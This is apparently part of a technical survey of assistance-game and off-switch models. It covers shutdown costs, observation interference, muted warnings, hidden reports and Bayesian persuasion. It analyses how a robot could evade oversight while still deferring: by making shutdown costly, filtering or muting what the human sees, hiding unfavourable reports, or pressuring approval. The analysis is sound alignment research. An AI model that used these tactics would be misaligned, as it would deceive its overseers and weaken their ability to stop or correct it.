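A robot can also make shutdown worse on purpose. This gains it nothing if the human is rational and knows U, because it shares her loss. It can gain if her choices are noisy. Suppose it makes shutdown worth −L to her instead of 0, for example by starting a job that is dangerous to leave half done. She now compares U with −L. As before, she errs 20% of the time when the two options differ by 5 units, and less often when they differ by more.

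| Cost of stopping, L | She blocks a good action | She allows a harmful one | Payoff if robot is 60% sure | Payoff if robot is 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 2.00 | 3.95 |
| 10 | 1.5% | 80% | 0.46 | 4.66 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 98% | 0.89 | 4.87 |
| Robot acts without asking | – | – | 1.00 | 4.90 |

The robot that is 60% sure does worse if it raises L, the cost of stopping, because it needs the human's judgement. The robot that is 99% sure would rather act without asking. If its designers have made that impossible, it can get almost the same payoff by raising L until she hardly ever presses the switch, while still proposing its action, waiting for her answer and abiding by it.

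Carey and Everitt have a condition against this, which they call caution. A robot is cautious if

E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

where U_{S=0} is the utility the human would get if the robot, having done everything else it does, shut down. Zero stands for a neutral level, so the condition says that shutdown must leave her, on average, no worse off than that. Every robot in the table with a positive L fails it.

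Carey and Everitt include caution in their fuller definition of human control because obedience and vigilance do not cover the case. If stopping would leave the human 10 below neutral and continuing would leave her 5 below, a vigilant human is right to let the robot continue, and she ends up below neutral without anyone having broken a rule. They make the same criticism of Alex Turner's non-obstruction test. A robot passes that test if the human does at least as well with it running as with it shut down, even if her wishes change, so it can pass by making shutdown worse.

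Caution can lower the human's expected payoff even when the robot is not trying to trap her. Suppose the robot is again 60% sure that its action is good, the human is rational, and there is a 50% chance that the opportunity lapses while she thinks. Asking first is worth 1.5, and acting without asking is worth 1. The robot could also start at once and let her stop the job halfway, at a loss of 2. She would stop it only if the action was harmful, so this plan is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2. It is the best plan on the robot's beliefs, but caution rules it out because shutdown would leave her at −2. Asking first instead lowers her expected payoff by 0.7, but lets her stop the robot at no loss if those beliefs are wrong.

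Whether a robot counts as cautious depends on where the neutral level lies. Carey and Everitt leave this open, since one can shift any utility scale to put zero at the required level. If neutral means her situation with the robot running well, hardly any useful robot is cautious, because stopping it always loses something. If it means her situation before the robot arrived, a useful robot can be cautious as long as she can go back to the old arrangement. That gets harder as people forget how to do the work or sell the old equipment, even if the robot intends none of this. The condition also applies only to the average outcome, so it allows a 1% chance of a loss of 50 on shutdown if the other 99% of shutdowns leave her 1 above neutral. Carey and Everitt assume that her utility scale already reflects any special dread of such losses.

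Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who could compute U_{S=0} exactly would already know the human's values and have little need of an off switch. They point instead to training penalties that favour small or reversible effects, which don't require a precise account of those values. Shutdown also needs a definition, because cutting the power may be dangerous if the system runs an electricity network, and may achieve nothing if the system has passed its work to other systems. Carey and Everitt say that a system should ideally end its influence on the world and hand control back responsibly, so one that runs an electricity network would have to keep working until somebody else is ready to take over.

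## Filtering what the human sees

A robot that waits for the human's answer, obeys it and makes itself easy to shut down can still choose what she sees before she answers. It may shorten a log, sort her messages or mute an alarm. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study a robot that does this even though its only goal is to serve hers. They prove that in some games the robot must hide things from her for the two of them to do as well as possible, even when it could show her those things without giving anything else up.

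### What counts as interference

Their setting is a partially observable assistance game, in which each player may see only part of the state of the world. At each step, each player gets an observation and takes an action, and the actions can change both the world and what the other player observes next. Finding an optimal policy pair is extremely hard in general (NEXP-hard), so a real robot may fall short of the optimal behavior the theorems describe, in ways they don't cover.

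To compare how much two actions let the human see, Emmons and colleagues use an idea that David Blackwell developed in the 1950s. Suppose one action would give her the signal X and another would give her the signal Y. Y is at most as informative as X if there is a function F, which may involve some randomness, such that

F(X) has the same distribution as Y, in every state of the world

In other words, someone with X could produce Y without knowing the state. A person with a thermometer reading can work out whether it is freezing, but someone who knows only that it is freezing can't recover the reading. F has to be the same in every state because the person applying it doesn't know the state. Often neither signal can be produced from the other, as with a thermometer and a rain gauge, and then neither is more informative.

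The robot interferes with the human's observations if it takes one action when another would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate payoff, but would have given her a strictly more informative signal whatever she did. Emmons and colleagues require equal payoffs because they want to set aside the ordinary trade-off between keeping her informed and getting things done. This makes the definition narrow. If reading an alarm takes a moment of her time, and that moment has any value, muting the alarm doesn't count as interference. They also acknowledge that the definition has small flaws. For example, withholding a version number that she read a minute ago and that cannot have changed can count as interference. They don't think fixing this would change their results.

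### When the robot knows nothing she doesn't

Suppose the robot is installing a software package on a remote machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the package is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and the pair gets 0. The robot does best by turning logging on first, even though the log will show her when the installation has failed. She then runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and the pair gets 0.5 on average.

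Emmons and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's outputs and the system learns to produce what they prefer. Lang and co-authors showed in 2024 that this method can reward a system for hiding error messages, because work without visible errors gets better ratings. In the assistance game, the robot earns the payoff of the experiment itself and gets nothing for a good rating.

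Their Theorem 4.2 generalises the example. If the robot has no private information, meaning that the human's observations determine the robot's, then some optimal policy pair has the robot never interfere. If the robot sometimes hides something in an optimal pair, it can show that thing instead without changing the payoff. The human knows what the robot has observed and what its original policy was, so she knows when it would have hidden something. She can then apply F to what she now sees to work out what she would have seen, and act as she would have acted. The payoff stays the same, so the new pair is also optimal.

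### The software list

The proof no longer holds once the robot knows something the human doesn't. In the paper's main example, a human asks her computer, the robot, which versions of CUDA she could install. CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Of the ten versions, some are available, and only some of those work with the rest of her software. She can see which versions are available, and the robot can see which are compatible. The robot can only remove versions from the list before she reads it, and can't send her a message. She then tries to install one version, and the pair gets 1 if it is both available and compatible and 0 otherwise.

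In the formal version of the game, at least one version is both available and compatible, and all combinations that meet this condition are equally likely. If the robot leaves the list alone, the human can only pick an available version at random, which works about 53% of the time. If the robot removes every incompatible version, any version she picks will work, and the pair gets the maximum payoff of 1. Of the robot's 1,024 possible ways to edit the list, only leaving it alone avoids interference, so every optimal policy pair in this game involves interference (Proposition 4.4).

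The human can't undo or imitate the filtering here, because what the robot removes depends on facts she has never seen. But she doesn't need to know that the list is filtered, because picking any listed version is her best response either way.

Letting the robot send messages to her would help, but letting her send messages to the robot wouldn't, because she is the one missing information. Theorem 4.5 shows that if the robot can send her everything it knows without penalty, some optimal policy pair has no interference. In the example, the robot would need to send ten yes-or-no answers. It couldn't just name one good version, because it doesn't see which versions are available.

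Emmons and colleagues think the problem can remain despite this theorem, even for a robot that can send text messages. The human needs time and effort to read the messages, and she has to understand them well enough to act on them. If she can't do both, a shorter list may be the robot's best way to pass on what it knows.

### One edited list and the rule behind it

Proposition 4.4 concerns single actions. It classifies the removal of version 4 as interference by comparing a list without version 4 to a list with it. The robot's reason for removing version 4 doesn't affect this comparison, which would be the same if the robot removed versions at random.

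A human learns more from the filtered list if she knows the robot's rule. If the rule is to remove every incompatible version and no others, she knows that every version still listed is available and compatible. She no longer finds out which incompatible versions are available, but she learns something about compatibility that the full list doesn't show. Neither list can be derived from the other, so the full list is not more informative than the filtered one.

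Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for policies. A robot's policy interferes if, at some step, the robot could choose its actions in another way that would have the same effects on the world and the payoff but leave a human who knows the policy better informed. They prove in Theorem 4.7 that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal policy pair without such interference. This is consistent with Proposition 4.4 because a human who can interpret a gap in the list learns something from it, even though the gap would only withhold information from someone who couldn't.

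The proof uses the optimal robot policy that leaves the human least uncertain about the state of the world. No other policy with the same effects can be more informative. If one were, the human could blur its signals herself and act as before, so that policy would also be optimal. But it would leave her less uncertain than the policy chosen, which contradicts the choice.

Another example shows a wider gap between the two definitions. By default, the human sees a random number between −20 and 0 if it is cold outside and between 0 and 40 if it is warm. The robot has some hints about the temperature and can replace the number with any other. If it always substitutes its best estimate of the temperature in degrees, every replacement is interference, because it removes a number that would have told her whether it was cold. Yet she ends up knowing more about the weather than before, provided she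 knows what the new number stands for.

The policy definition also covers what the robot doesn't do. If the robot knows a door is locked, it could show the human by visibly trying the handle, and a policy of not trying would withhold that information.

Theorem 4.7 guarantees only that at least one optimal policy pair is free of interference. In that pair, the human follows her own optimal policy, which may include decoding the robot's actions. If she acts out of habit instead, a robot that responds optimally to her habits may gain by interfering at both levels. In other examples from the same paper, the robot interferes to learn her preferences, or because she makes fewer mistakes with a short summary than with a full account.

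### What she has to know about the filter

Beliefs are calibrated if things a person considers 70% likely turn out to be true 70% of the time. Emmons and colleagues prove that a human who knows the game and the robot's policy can form calibrated beliefs even while the robot interferes with what she sees. She treats the robot as part of the world that affects her observations, and updates by the rules of probability. If the robot changes its policy between rounds, she also needs to know how it changes. If she doesn't know the policy, a calibrated prior over the possible policies is enough. Interference then makes her less certain but not systematically wrong, so the paper avoids calling it deception.

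This condition is demanding. If a robot's makers keep retraining it, the human would need to know how the training changes its filtering, or have well-founded probabilities for the possible changes. Otherwise, the theorems don't guarantee that her beliefs are accurate. In the software example, the human can install the right version and still wrongly believe that the versions missing from the list were unavailable.

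Economists study a similar problem called information design, in which one party decides what another sees. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) applies it to an algorithm that picks which features of a case to show a human decision-maker, and accounts for differences in how sophisticated decision-makers are. The robot can't adjust for this unless it knows how sophisticated the human is.

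### Five products

Hiding things also destroys information. Emmons and colleagues measure this in a simulated game with five products, each worth the sum of two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. The human sees the first number for every product, while the robot sees the second for only some of them. The robot hides a fixed quantity of products, from none to four, and the human picks one of the rest. The robot's best method is to hide the products with the lowest second numbers, counting any it can't see as 0.5.

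The simulated human follows the Boltzmann model, applied to the number she sees, and ignores the fact that the robot has made a selection. The simulation covers nine noise levels, from almost random choice to almost perfect choice, with 30,000 trials to estimate each payoff. The paper plots the results as curves. At the two extremes, where she always picks the highest number or picks completely at random, elementary probability gives the exact averages:

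| Products hidden | Perfect chooser, robot sees 0 | Perfect chooser, robot sees 2 | Perfect chooser, robot sees 5 | Random chooser, robot sees 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 | 1.21 |

If the human chooses perfectly, the robot should hide more products as it sees more of the second numbers, but it should never leave her only one. Each hidden product lowers the best first number she can find and raises the average second number among those that remain. If the robot sees none of the second numbers, hiding products only does harm, which agrees with Theorem 4.2. If it sees two, it should hide one product, for a gain of 0.02. If it sees all five, it should hide two or three, for a gain of 0.08.

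When the human chooses at random, the robot does best by hiding four of the five products, which amounts to choosing for her. It gains 0.21 by doing so, about eleven times as much as with the perfect chooser, although it sees only two numbers and she sees five. The numbers she sees don't help because she doesn't act on them.

The experiment understates the robot's incentive to hide in one respect, because the robot must hide the same number of products every time. When the chooser is perfect and the robot sees one second number, always hiding one product is slightly worse than hiding none. A robot that could decide case by case would hide the product it had inspected whenever that product's second number was below 1/3, and would gain about 0.01.

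Filtering is also a crude way for the robot to share what it knows. Suppose it sees all five second numbers and tells her what they are. A perfect chooser would then add them up herself and get 1.48 on average, compared with 1.42 with the best filter and 1.33 with no filter. The best filter therefore provides a little over half of the gain she would get from being told the numbers.

### Muting the false alarms

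Private information matters more when the human can shut the robot down, because a robot that can't share what it knows has a reason to bypass her. Garber and colleagues show this with a robot helping a woman delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the robot knows which version its code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely. Running matching code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0. Code for 1.0 fails harmlessly on 2.0 (−1), but code for 2.0 crashes a computer running 1.0 (−5).

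If the robot always asks, the human can base her decision only on her own version. She says no if she has 1.0 and yes if she has 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the robot runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. This is the only optimal policy pair, and under it the robot bypasses her half the time. If the robot could tell her which code it had, she could decide every case correctly, and the average would be 2.

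Such a robot can also filter the warnings the human sees. In a constructed case, a robot proposes to run a machine overnight. Running it is worth +5 if the human wants the output and the machine is sound, and −5 otherwise. She wants the output on 80% of nights, and only she knows which nights. The machine has a fault on 25% of nights, independently of what she wants, so the job is good with probability 0.6, as in the running example.

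A sensor sounds a warning whenever there is a fault, and also on a fifth of the nights when there isn't one. Only the robot can tell a real warning from a false one. If the human hears a warning, it has a 62.5% chance of being real, so she is right to switch the robot off.

| Arrangement | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Every warning reaches her, robot always asks | 2.40 |
| Every warning reaches her, robot runs the machine without asking when the warning is false | 2.85 |
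| Only real warnings reach her, robot always asks | 3.00 |
| No warning reaches her, robot always asks | 2.00 |

Muting the false warnings is the best policy because it earns a payoff of 3, the same as a flawless human would get. It also keeps the robot deferring to the human every night. If designers removed the filter and changed nothing else, the robot would do better to run the machine without asking whenever it knew the warning was false.

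So the muting helps her decide. Each time the robot mutes a warning, it interferes at the level of the action, because she would have learned more if the warning had sounded. As a policy, though, muting gives her more information about the machine than the raw sensor does. If she knows the rule, silence means that nothing is wrong with the machine, and she could reproduce the raw sensor's signal by adding false alarms to a random one in five silent nights.

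The robot misleads her only if she doesn't know that rule. In that case, she takes the silence at face value and believes that the sensor is quiet when it isn't. She acts on that belief, and would have switched the robot off had she heard the sensor. The robot knows the truth and mutes the warning to get her to allow the job. This meets all the conditions of the causal definition of deception that Sahbane and colleagues use. If she does know the rule, she would have allowed the job even after hearing that the sensor had gone off and that the robot had muted it, so she isn't relying on a false belief and the robot hasn't deceived her. Her answers and the payoff are the same in both cases.

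A human who doesn't know about the muting will also think the sensor is more accurate than it is. Over 100 nights it sounds about 40 times, but she hears only the 25 real warnings. As far as she can tell, it has never been wrong, so she has no reason to get it repaired. The robot's payoff in a one-round game doesn't include this effect.

The harder case is a robot that thinks it can tell real warnings from false ones but sometimes can't. Let e be the share of real warnings that it mutes by mistake. The human's average payoff is then 3 − e, which is higher than her payoff with no filter when e is below 0.6 and equal to it when e is 0.6.

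Her estimate of the danger depends on what she knows about the robot. If it mutes 10% of real warnings and she knows this, she puts the risk of a fault on a silent night at about 3%, which is correct. If she takes the silence at face value, she puts it at zero. If she doesn't know what sort of robot she has, and gives equal odds to a perfect filter and to one that mutes everything, she puts it at 1 in 7. That estimate is calibrated if half of such robots really are perfect filters. If her robot mutes everything, the actual risk is 1 in 4, and she can't tell this from the silence.

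Alternatively, the robot can send every warning and mark the ones it considers false. Garber and colleagues prove that when the robot can send the human its whole observation, some optimal policy pair leaves every decision to her, though a channel that carries only part of what it knows can make it defer less. In the example, marked warnings are worth 3 if she believes the marks, the same as muting, but she can also look into a marked warning herself. If she caught half of the robot's mistakes that way, the payoff would be 3 − e/2 instead of 3 − e. A robot that is sure of its own judgement sets e to zero and expects no gain from her checks, so it will mute the warnings if reading the marks takes her any time or effort.

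## Persuading a human whose judgement the robot distrusts

The robot that muted false alarms improved the human's decisions by passing on information she lacked. A robot can also want to change her decision when it has no such information, for example because it thinks she makes too many mistakes or is too pessimistic about its plans. It still shares her goal and expects to leave her better off.

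### Pressure without information

Some influence makes a "yes" more likely without telling the human anything about the action. The robot might ask again after a refusal, start a countdown, or make "allow" the default button. Suppose this raises the probability that she approves by d, whatever the action is worth. Waiting for her answer is then worth

E[(π(U) + d)·U] = E[π(U)·U] + d·E[U]

The value of waiting changes by d·E[U], so the robot gains by pushing her to allow the action if E[U] is positive and to refuse it if E[U] is negative. In the running example E[U] is 1, so a d of 0.2 raises the value of waiting from 2.0 to 2.2. She now allows every good action, but also 40% of harmful ones, up from 20%.

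Once the human approves every good action, further pressure from the robot lowers the payoff, because it can only lead her to approve more harmful ones. A rational human who knows U approves every good action without persuasion, so any pressure on her lowers the payoff.

The gain of 0.2 depends on the robot's initial belief about U. If the action is in fact good only 40% of the time, the same pressure lowers the human's average payoff from 1.0 to 0.8.

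Raising approval by the same amount in every case is a crude model of pressure. In the Boltzmann model, a more natural choice is for pressure to add a fixed amount to how valuable the action seems to the human. A robot that is 60% sure of its action then gains little, at most about 0.03. But a robot that is more than about 94% sure does better the harder it pushes, until she approves everything. If such a robot can't bypass her, it can pressure her into approving, which works about as well for it as attaching a penalty to stopping it.

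### A manual or a summary

Emmons and colleagues proved that a robot with no private information never needs to hide anything from a human who plays optimally, but they also showed that this guarantee fails for a noisy human. In their example, the human has to choose between two settings for a command on her computer. Each setting is equally likely to be the better one. The better setting is worth 1 or 7, with equal odds, and the other is worth 0. Without knowing the answer itself, the robot chooses whether to show her the full manual, which tells her which setting is better and by how much, or a short summary, which tells her only which is better. The arithmetic would be the same if her options were "allow" and "switch off".

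A rational human picks the better setting with either document and gets 4 on average. A Boltzmann human whose noise parameter β is 1 gets

- manual: ½·7·e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½·1·e/(e + 1) ≈ 3.86
- summary: 4·e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.93

With the manual, she errs 0.1% of the time when 7 is at stake and 27% of the time when 1 is at stake. With the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4 in every case and errs 1.8% of the time, which is slightly more often for the large choices and much less often for the small ones.

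Emmons and colleagues say the manual does worse because it is more complicated and therefore easier to misread, but nothing in their formulas represents length or complexity. The manual does worse only because half the time she learns from it that the choice hardly matters, and the Boltzmann human then chooses almost at random. Real readers may well make more mistakes with long documents, but showing this would need a different model or a test with people, and Emmons and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

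Proposition 6.3 extends the example to every level of noise. In the table, β multiplies the stakes, so a larger β means a more rational human. For any β, there is a game in which neither player has private information but every optimal policy pair for a human with that β has the robot interfere, at the level of both actions and policies. The proof only rescales the payoffs, because making them all ten times smaller has the same effect on the human's choices as making her ten times noisier. The proposition guarantees that such a game exists for each β, not that a noisy human is usually better off with less information. In the example itself, whether she is better off with less depends on how noisy she is.

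| β | With the manual | With the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.26 | 2.92 |
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 2 | 3.94 | 4.00 |

The summary is better when β is above about 0.77, but by at most 0.09. The manual is better by as much as 0.34 when her choices are very noisy, because she then needs to see that 7 is at stake to choose carefully. So if the robot overestimates how rational she is, simplifying can hurt her more than it could have helped.

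Emmons and colleagues prove that the results at both ends of the table hold for any single choice. Extra information doesn't hurt if the human is noisy enough, but information that reveals only how much better the best option is will hurt if she is rational enough. (The paper prints the second result with its inequality reversed, but the proof supports the version given here.) In this model, the robot simplifies for people who are fairly rational and gives the full account to those who are close to guessing, although one might expect it to simplify most for the people whose judgement it trusts least.

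A robot that had read the manual itself could go further by showing her the manual when 7 is at stake and the summary when 1 is at stake. If she doesn't know the robot's rule and takes the summary at face value, she treats a choice worth 1 as if it were worth 4, and her average payoff rises to 3.99. If she knows the rule, she recognises the summary as a sign of low stakes, chooses carelessly, and gets 3.86 again.

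### A report that would change only her mind

The robot may also distrust the human because she starts from different beliefs. Suppose neither knows U, which is again +5 or −5. The robot thinks the action is 80% likely to be good, and the human thinks 55%. The robot has a report on the action, and such reports are right 70% of the time, whether the action is good or bad.

Without a report, she allows the action because her estimate of 55% is high enough. She also allows it after a good report. A bad report lowers her estimate to 34%, and she switches the robot off. The same bad report lowers the robot's estimate only to 63%, so the robot still expects to gain about 1.3 by going ahead.

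| What the robot does | Payoff by the robot's beliefs | Payoff by the human's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Hides a bad report | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Shows every report | 2.5 | 1.25 |

Given their beliefs, the human and the robot are each right to prefer a different row. Hiding bad reports does better if the true chance of success is above 70%, the accuracy of the report. If the human's 55% is correct, hiding them lowers her payoff by 0.75 on average. The robot cannot give her estimate any weight in this calculation because it uses its own, and by that estimate her decision to stop is a mistake worth preventing.

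If the human doesn't know the report exists, hiding it deceives her just as muting the alarms did, though only about the report. The robot sincerely believes that the action is probably good.

Even unrestricted communication can't settle this disagreement. Emmons and colleagues proved that a robot has no need to interfere if it can tell the human everything it knows, but in their games both players start from the same probabilities. If the robot's 80% came from evidence the human lacked, it could share that evidence, and she would also arrive at 80% and let the robot continue even after a bad report. The conflict remains only if they still disagree after seeing the same evidence because they started from different probabilities.

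Economists call this kind of disagreement heterogeneous priors. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, suggest that it can arise when there aren't enough experiments or records to bring people to a consensus. They also prove that if two people agree on how reliable a piece of evidence is, each one's new belief determines the other's, whatever the evidence was. The robot puts the odds of success at 4 to 1 and the human puts them at 11 to 9, so the robot's odds are about 3.3 times hers. Evidence multiplies both odds by the same factor, so this ratio doesn't change. Whenever the evidence leaves the robot's estimate between 50% and about 77%, the robot will therefore want to go ahead and she will want to stop.

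Conclusive evidence ends the disagreement. The robot's odds that its action is good are 3.3 times the human's, but if the evidence rules that out, both odds are zero. If the report were always right, the robot would expect 4 from showing it and 3 from hiding it, and the human would expect 2.75 instead of 0.5. If the report is more than 80% accurate, an unfavourable result changes both their minds, and if it is less than 55% accurate, it changes neither. Between those levels, it changes only the human's mind, so the two come into conflict over the report.

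Alonso and Câmara give a general condition under which a sender, the party who controls the information, does best by revealing everything. Whatever the sender comes to believe, it must expect at least as high a payoff from letting the other party learn the truth as from saying nothing more. A robot that shares the human's payoff always meets this condition, because a human who knows the truth picks the option that is best for both of them. The robot would therefore reveal the state of the world if it could do so without giving anything up. It has a motive to withhold information only when the available evidence is inconclusive.

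A second report can remove that motive. Suppose two independent reports are each 70% accurate. If the reports disagree, they cancel out and both players want to go ahead. If both reports are bad, the robot's estimate falls to 42% and it wants to stop too. The robot expects 3.13 from showing her both reports, compared with 3.0 from showing her neither. By her beliefs, showing both is worth 1.36. *Slow persuasion* (2019) has a related result for a model in which a principal controls what an agent learns over time and the two differ only in their beliefs. When information is valuable, a sufficiently patient principal reveals everything, whatever the two believed at the start. That reason to reveal everything doesn't apply to an impatient robot, or to one with a single report and a deadline.

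### When she knows that a report exists

Hiding a bad report works less well if the human expects a report. If she knows that the robot has one and would have shown it to her if it were good, she infers from the robot's silence that the report is bad. She lowers her estimate to 34% and switches the robot off, just as if she had read it.

This is a small case of what economists call unravelling. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) considers a seller who can withhold facts about his product but can't falsify them, and shows that buyers expect anything he withholds to be unfavourable. The seller of the best product therefore shows his evidence to avoid being mistaken for the rest. Buyers then know that a silent seller's product isn't the best, so the seller of the second-best has a reason to speak up too. The argument repeats until only the seller of the worst product has nothing to gain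 by speaking.

The argument fails if disclosure is costly or if the seller may have no information, as the lecture slides *Disclosure models* (2025) explain using the example of company managers and investors. Silence may then mean that the seller has no news, or that the news is fairly good but not good enough to justify the cost of sharing it.

In the example, suppose the human thinks a report exists with probability q and knows that the robot shows good reports and hides bad ones. When she hears nothing, she compares the chance of success, 0.55 − 0.385q, with the chance of failure, 0.45 − 0.135q. She allows the action as long as q is below 0.4, so in that case the robot can safely hide a bad report even though she knows it would.

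The robot can also make a policy of never showing the human any report, good or bad. If she knows this, she learns nothing from its silence, even when she is sure that there is a report, so she goes back to her 55% and allows the action. But a robot with a good report has an incentive to show it, at least if the human is noisy and the report makes her a little more likely to approve. Once the robot starts showing good reports, she will treat silence as evidence of a bad one. The robot therefore needs a way to commit to silence, such as a fixed setting or a policy that its makers publish. It could also decline to order the report. A rule that requires a robot to show the human every test result doesn't stop it from choosing which tests to run.

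### The prosecutor and the judge

The standard model of persuasion by choosing tests comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while a judge wants the right verdict. Both start out believing that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate and must by law report the result in full. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

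The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent, so if the prosecutor investigates nothing, she always acquits. If his investigation always reveals whether the defendant is guilty, she convicts 30% of the time. The investigation that gets him the most convictions always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so 3/7 of the time when the defendant is innocent. After an incriminating result, the judge thinks there is exactly a 50% chance that the defendant is guilty, which in the model is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, twice the share who are guilty.

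The judge's beliefs after the test must average to her initial belief, and here they do, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only constraint on a sender who can design any test. The constraint also distinguishes their kind of persuasion from pressure, which can make the human approve more often without changing her beliefs. They explicitly rule out a sender who changes the receiver's payoffs.

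A prosecutor who shared the judge's aim and beliefs would choose the conclusive investigation. A difference in either can lead to slanted tests, and Alonso and Câmara show that the two are mathematically interchangeable. A sender whose beliefs differ from the receiver's chooses the same tests as one who shares the receiver's beliefs but whose payoff in each state is multiplied by the ratio of the first sender's probability for that state to the receiver's. In the report example, success counts for 5 × 0.80/0.55 ≈ 7.3 and failure for −5 × 0.20/0.45 ≈ −2.2. So a robot with an optimistic estimate and an honest concern for the human makes the same disclosures as a robot that agrees with her about the odds but cares less about her losses than her gains, and she can't tell from the disclosures which one she has. Alonso and Câmara prefer the version with different beliefs, because the adjusted payoffs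 are often hard to interpret.

Disagreement can also create a motive to choose odd tests. In another of their examples, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project whose benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects. The politician gives these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and the bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. He therefore expects a benefit of 1.7 and she expects 1.1, so she expects a complete test to lower his effort to 1.1 on average. She would do better with a test that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. She is 90% sure that it isn't, and learning this would raise his effort to 1.83. Allowing for the 10% chance that it is, she expects his effort to rise to 1.8 on average.

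The politician gains because she can choose a question whose answers can't be ranked from bad to good. According to *Information Validates the Prior* (2020), she would do best to run no test if the results of every available test could be ranked that way. But Alonso and Câmara show that when there are three or more possible states and the receiver acts on an average, as the bureaucrat does, some test benefits the sender for almost every pair of differing beliefs. Because the politician cares only about effort, she is more like a robot that wants approval for its own sake than one that shares the human's goal.

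### What she gains from a robot with other aims

If the robot does want approval for its own sake, the human may learn very little from it. In the example, the prosecutor's investigation changes many of the judge's verdicts, but she is still right only 70% of the time, as she would be if she acquitted everybody.

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, ask how far this extends when there are many questions. In their model, a human has to answer n yes-or-no questions and gets a point for each correct answer. An AI system knows all the answers and wants her to say "yes" as often as possible. One can think of the questions as separate proposals and of each "yes" as permission. The AI system commits to a rule for what it will reveal, and she knows the rule and reasons perfectly. Let R₀ be her expected score if she relies only on what she knew beforehand.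 Among the rules that are best for the AI system, take the one that is best for her. Yachbes and Tardos prove that her score is then at most

(n + R₀)/2

So she closes at most half the gap between her unaided score and a perfect one. Since she can always get at least half the answers right by herself, her score can't exceed 1.5 times R₀.

The proof gives each question one point if the human is right and one if she says "yes". A question can earn at most 1 point when the true answer is "no" and at most 2 when it is "yes", so each extra "yes" lowers the maximum number of questions she can get right. The AI system can also guarantee itself a certain number of "yes" answers. It can send her the true list of answers together with a decoy list, drawn at random from her prior beliefs, without marking which is which. She then says "yes" wherever either list does, because "yes" is at least 50% likely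 there. The AI system's best rule must do at least as well as this, which limits the number she can get right.

The formula is only an upper limit, and often she gains much less. If the answers to the questions are independent of each other, she gains nothing, because the AI system can treat each question the way the prosecutor treated his defendant. She can gain when the answers are connected, because the AI system then has to use one message for all the questions, and swaying her on one may reveal the answer to another. In a six-question example, her score rises from 3.1 to 3.9, and one of the messages settles four of the questions for her. The ratio of those scores is about 1.26, so the best possible limit is between 1.26 and 1.5.

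A single shutdown decision involves only one question, and in that case the human gains nothing from what the AI system tells her. She can't lose anything either, because she can ignore it, but this holds only if she knows the system's rule for choosing what to tell her and reasons perfectly. A human who makes mistakes and responds to pressure can end up worse off.

More than one adviser may help. Yachbes and Tardos cite a result by Natalie Collina and co-authors about a person who consults several AI systems with different aims. If some weighted mix of those aims comes close to her own, competition between the systems can leave her about as well off as a perfectly aligned system would. In *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026), the receiver can commit in advance to how she will decide. A simple rule fails for some starting beliefs, including the belief that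 every state is equally likely. But a richer class of rules can lead two senders to reveal everything, as long as she gives every state some chance at the start.

The human with one robot and one report can try something similar by announcing that she will switch the robot off unless it shows her a report. By her beliefs, this raises her payoff from 0.5 to 1.25 if a report always exists, though she loses 0.5 whenever one doesn't. The threat also works only if the robot needs her permission. By the robot's beliefs, showing her the report is worth 2.5 and acting without asking is worth 3.0, so a robot that can bypass her will do so.

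## Steering the evidence the robot learns from

A robot that pressures the human or hides a report from her is trying to change one decision. The robot also learns something about her goals from her answer, and it may act on that long afterwards. Depending on how it learns, it could therefore have a reason to influence her answers to change what it learns from them.

### Informative answers and favourable ones

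In an assistance game, the robot starts with a probability for each thing the human might want and revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule after everything she does. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac define their robot this way. In the running example, the robot is 60% sure that U is +5 and the human errs 20% of the time, so she says yes with probability 0.56. A yes raises the robot's estimate to about 86%, and a no lowers it to about 27%. Before it asks, the robot can work out what it will believe on average:

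0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.273 = 0.6

The robot's expected posterior (its average belief after the answer) equals its prior (its belief before the answer), however it asks. This is because a robot that knows a certain wording makes yes more likely also treats a yes to that wording as weaker evidence. The prosecutor faced the same constraint when he chose tests for the judge, but here it applies to the robot's own belief.

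Suppose one wording gets approval 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, both regardless of U. With either wording, the robot is still 60% sure after any answer. A second robot takes a yes to mean that U is +5 and a no to mean that U is −5. Both robots abide by the answer.

| Wording | Yes if U = +5 | Yes if U = −5 | Face-value learner expects | Bayesian robot expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
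| Leading | 90% | 90% | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Coin-toss | 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Clear | 80% | 20% | 2.8 | 2.0 |

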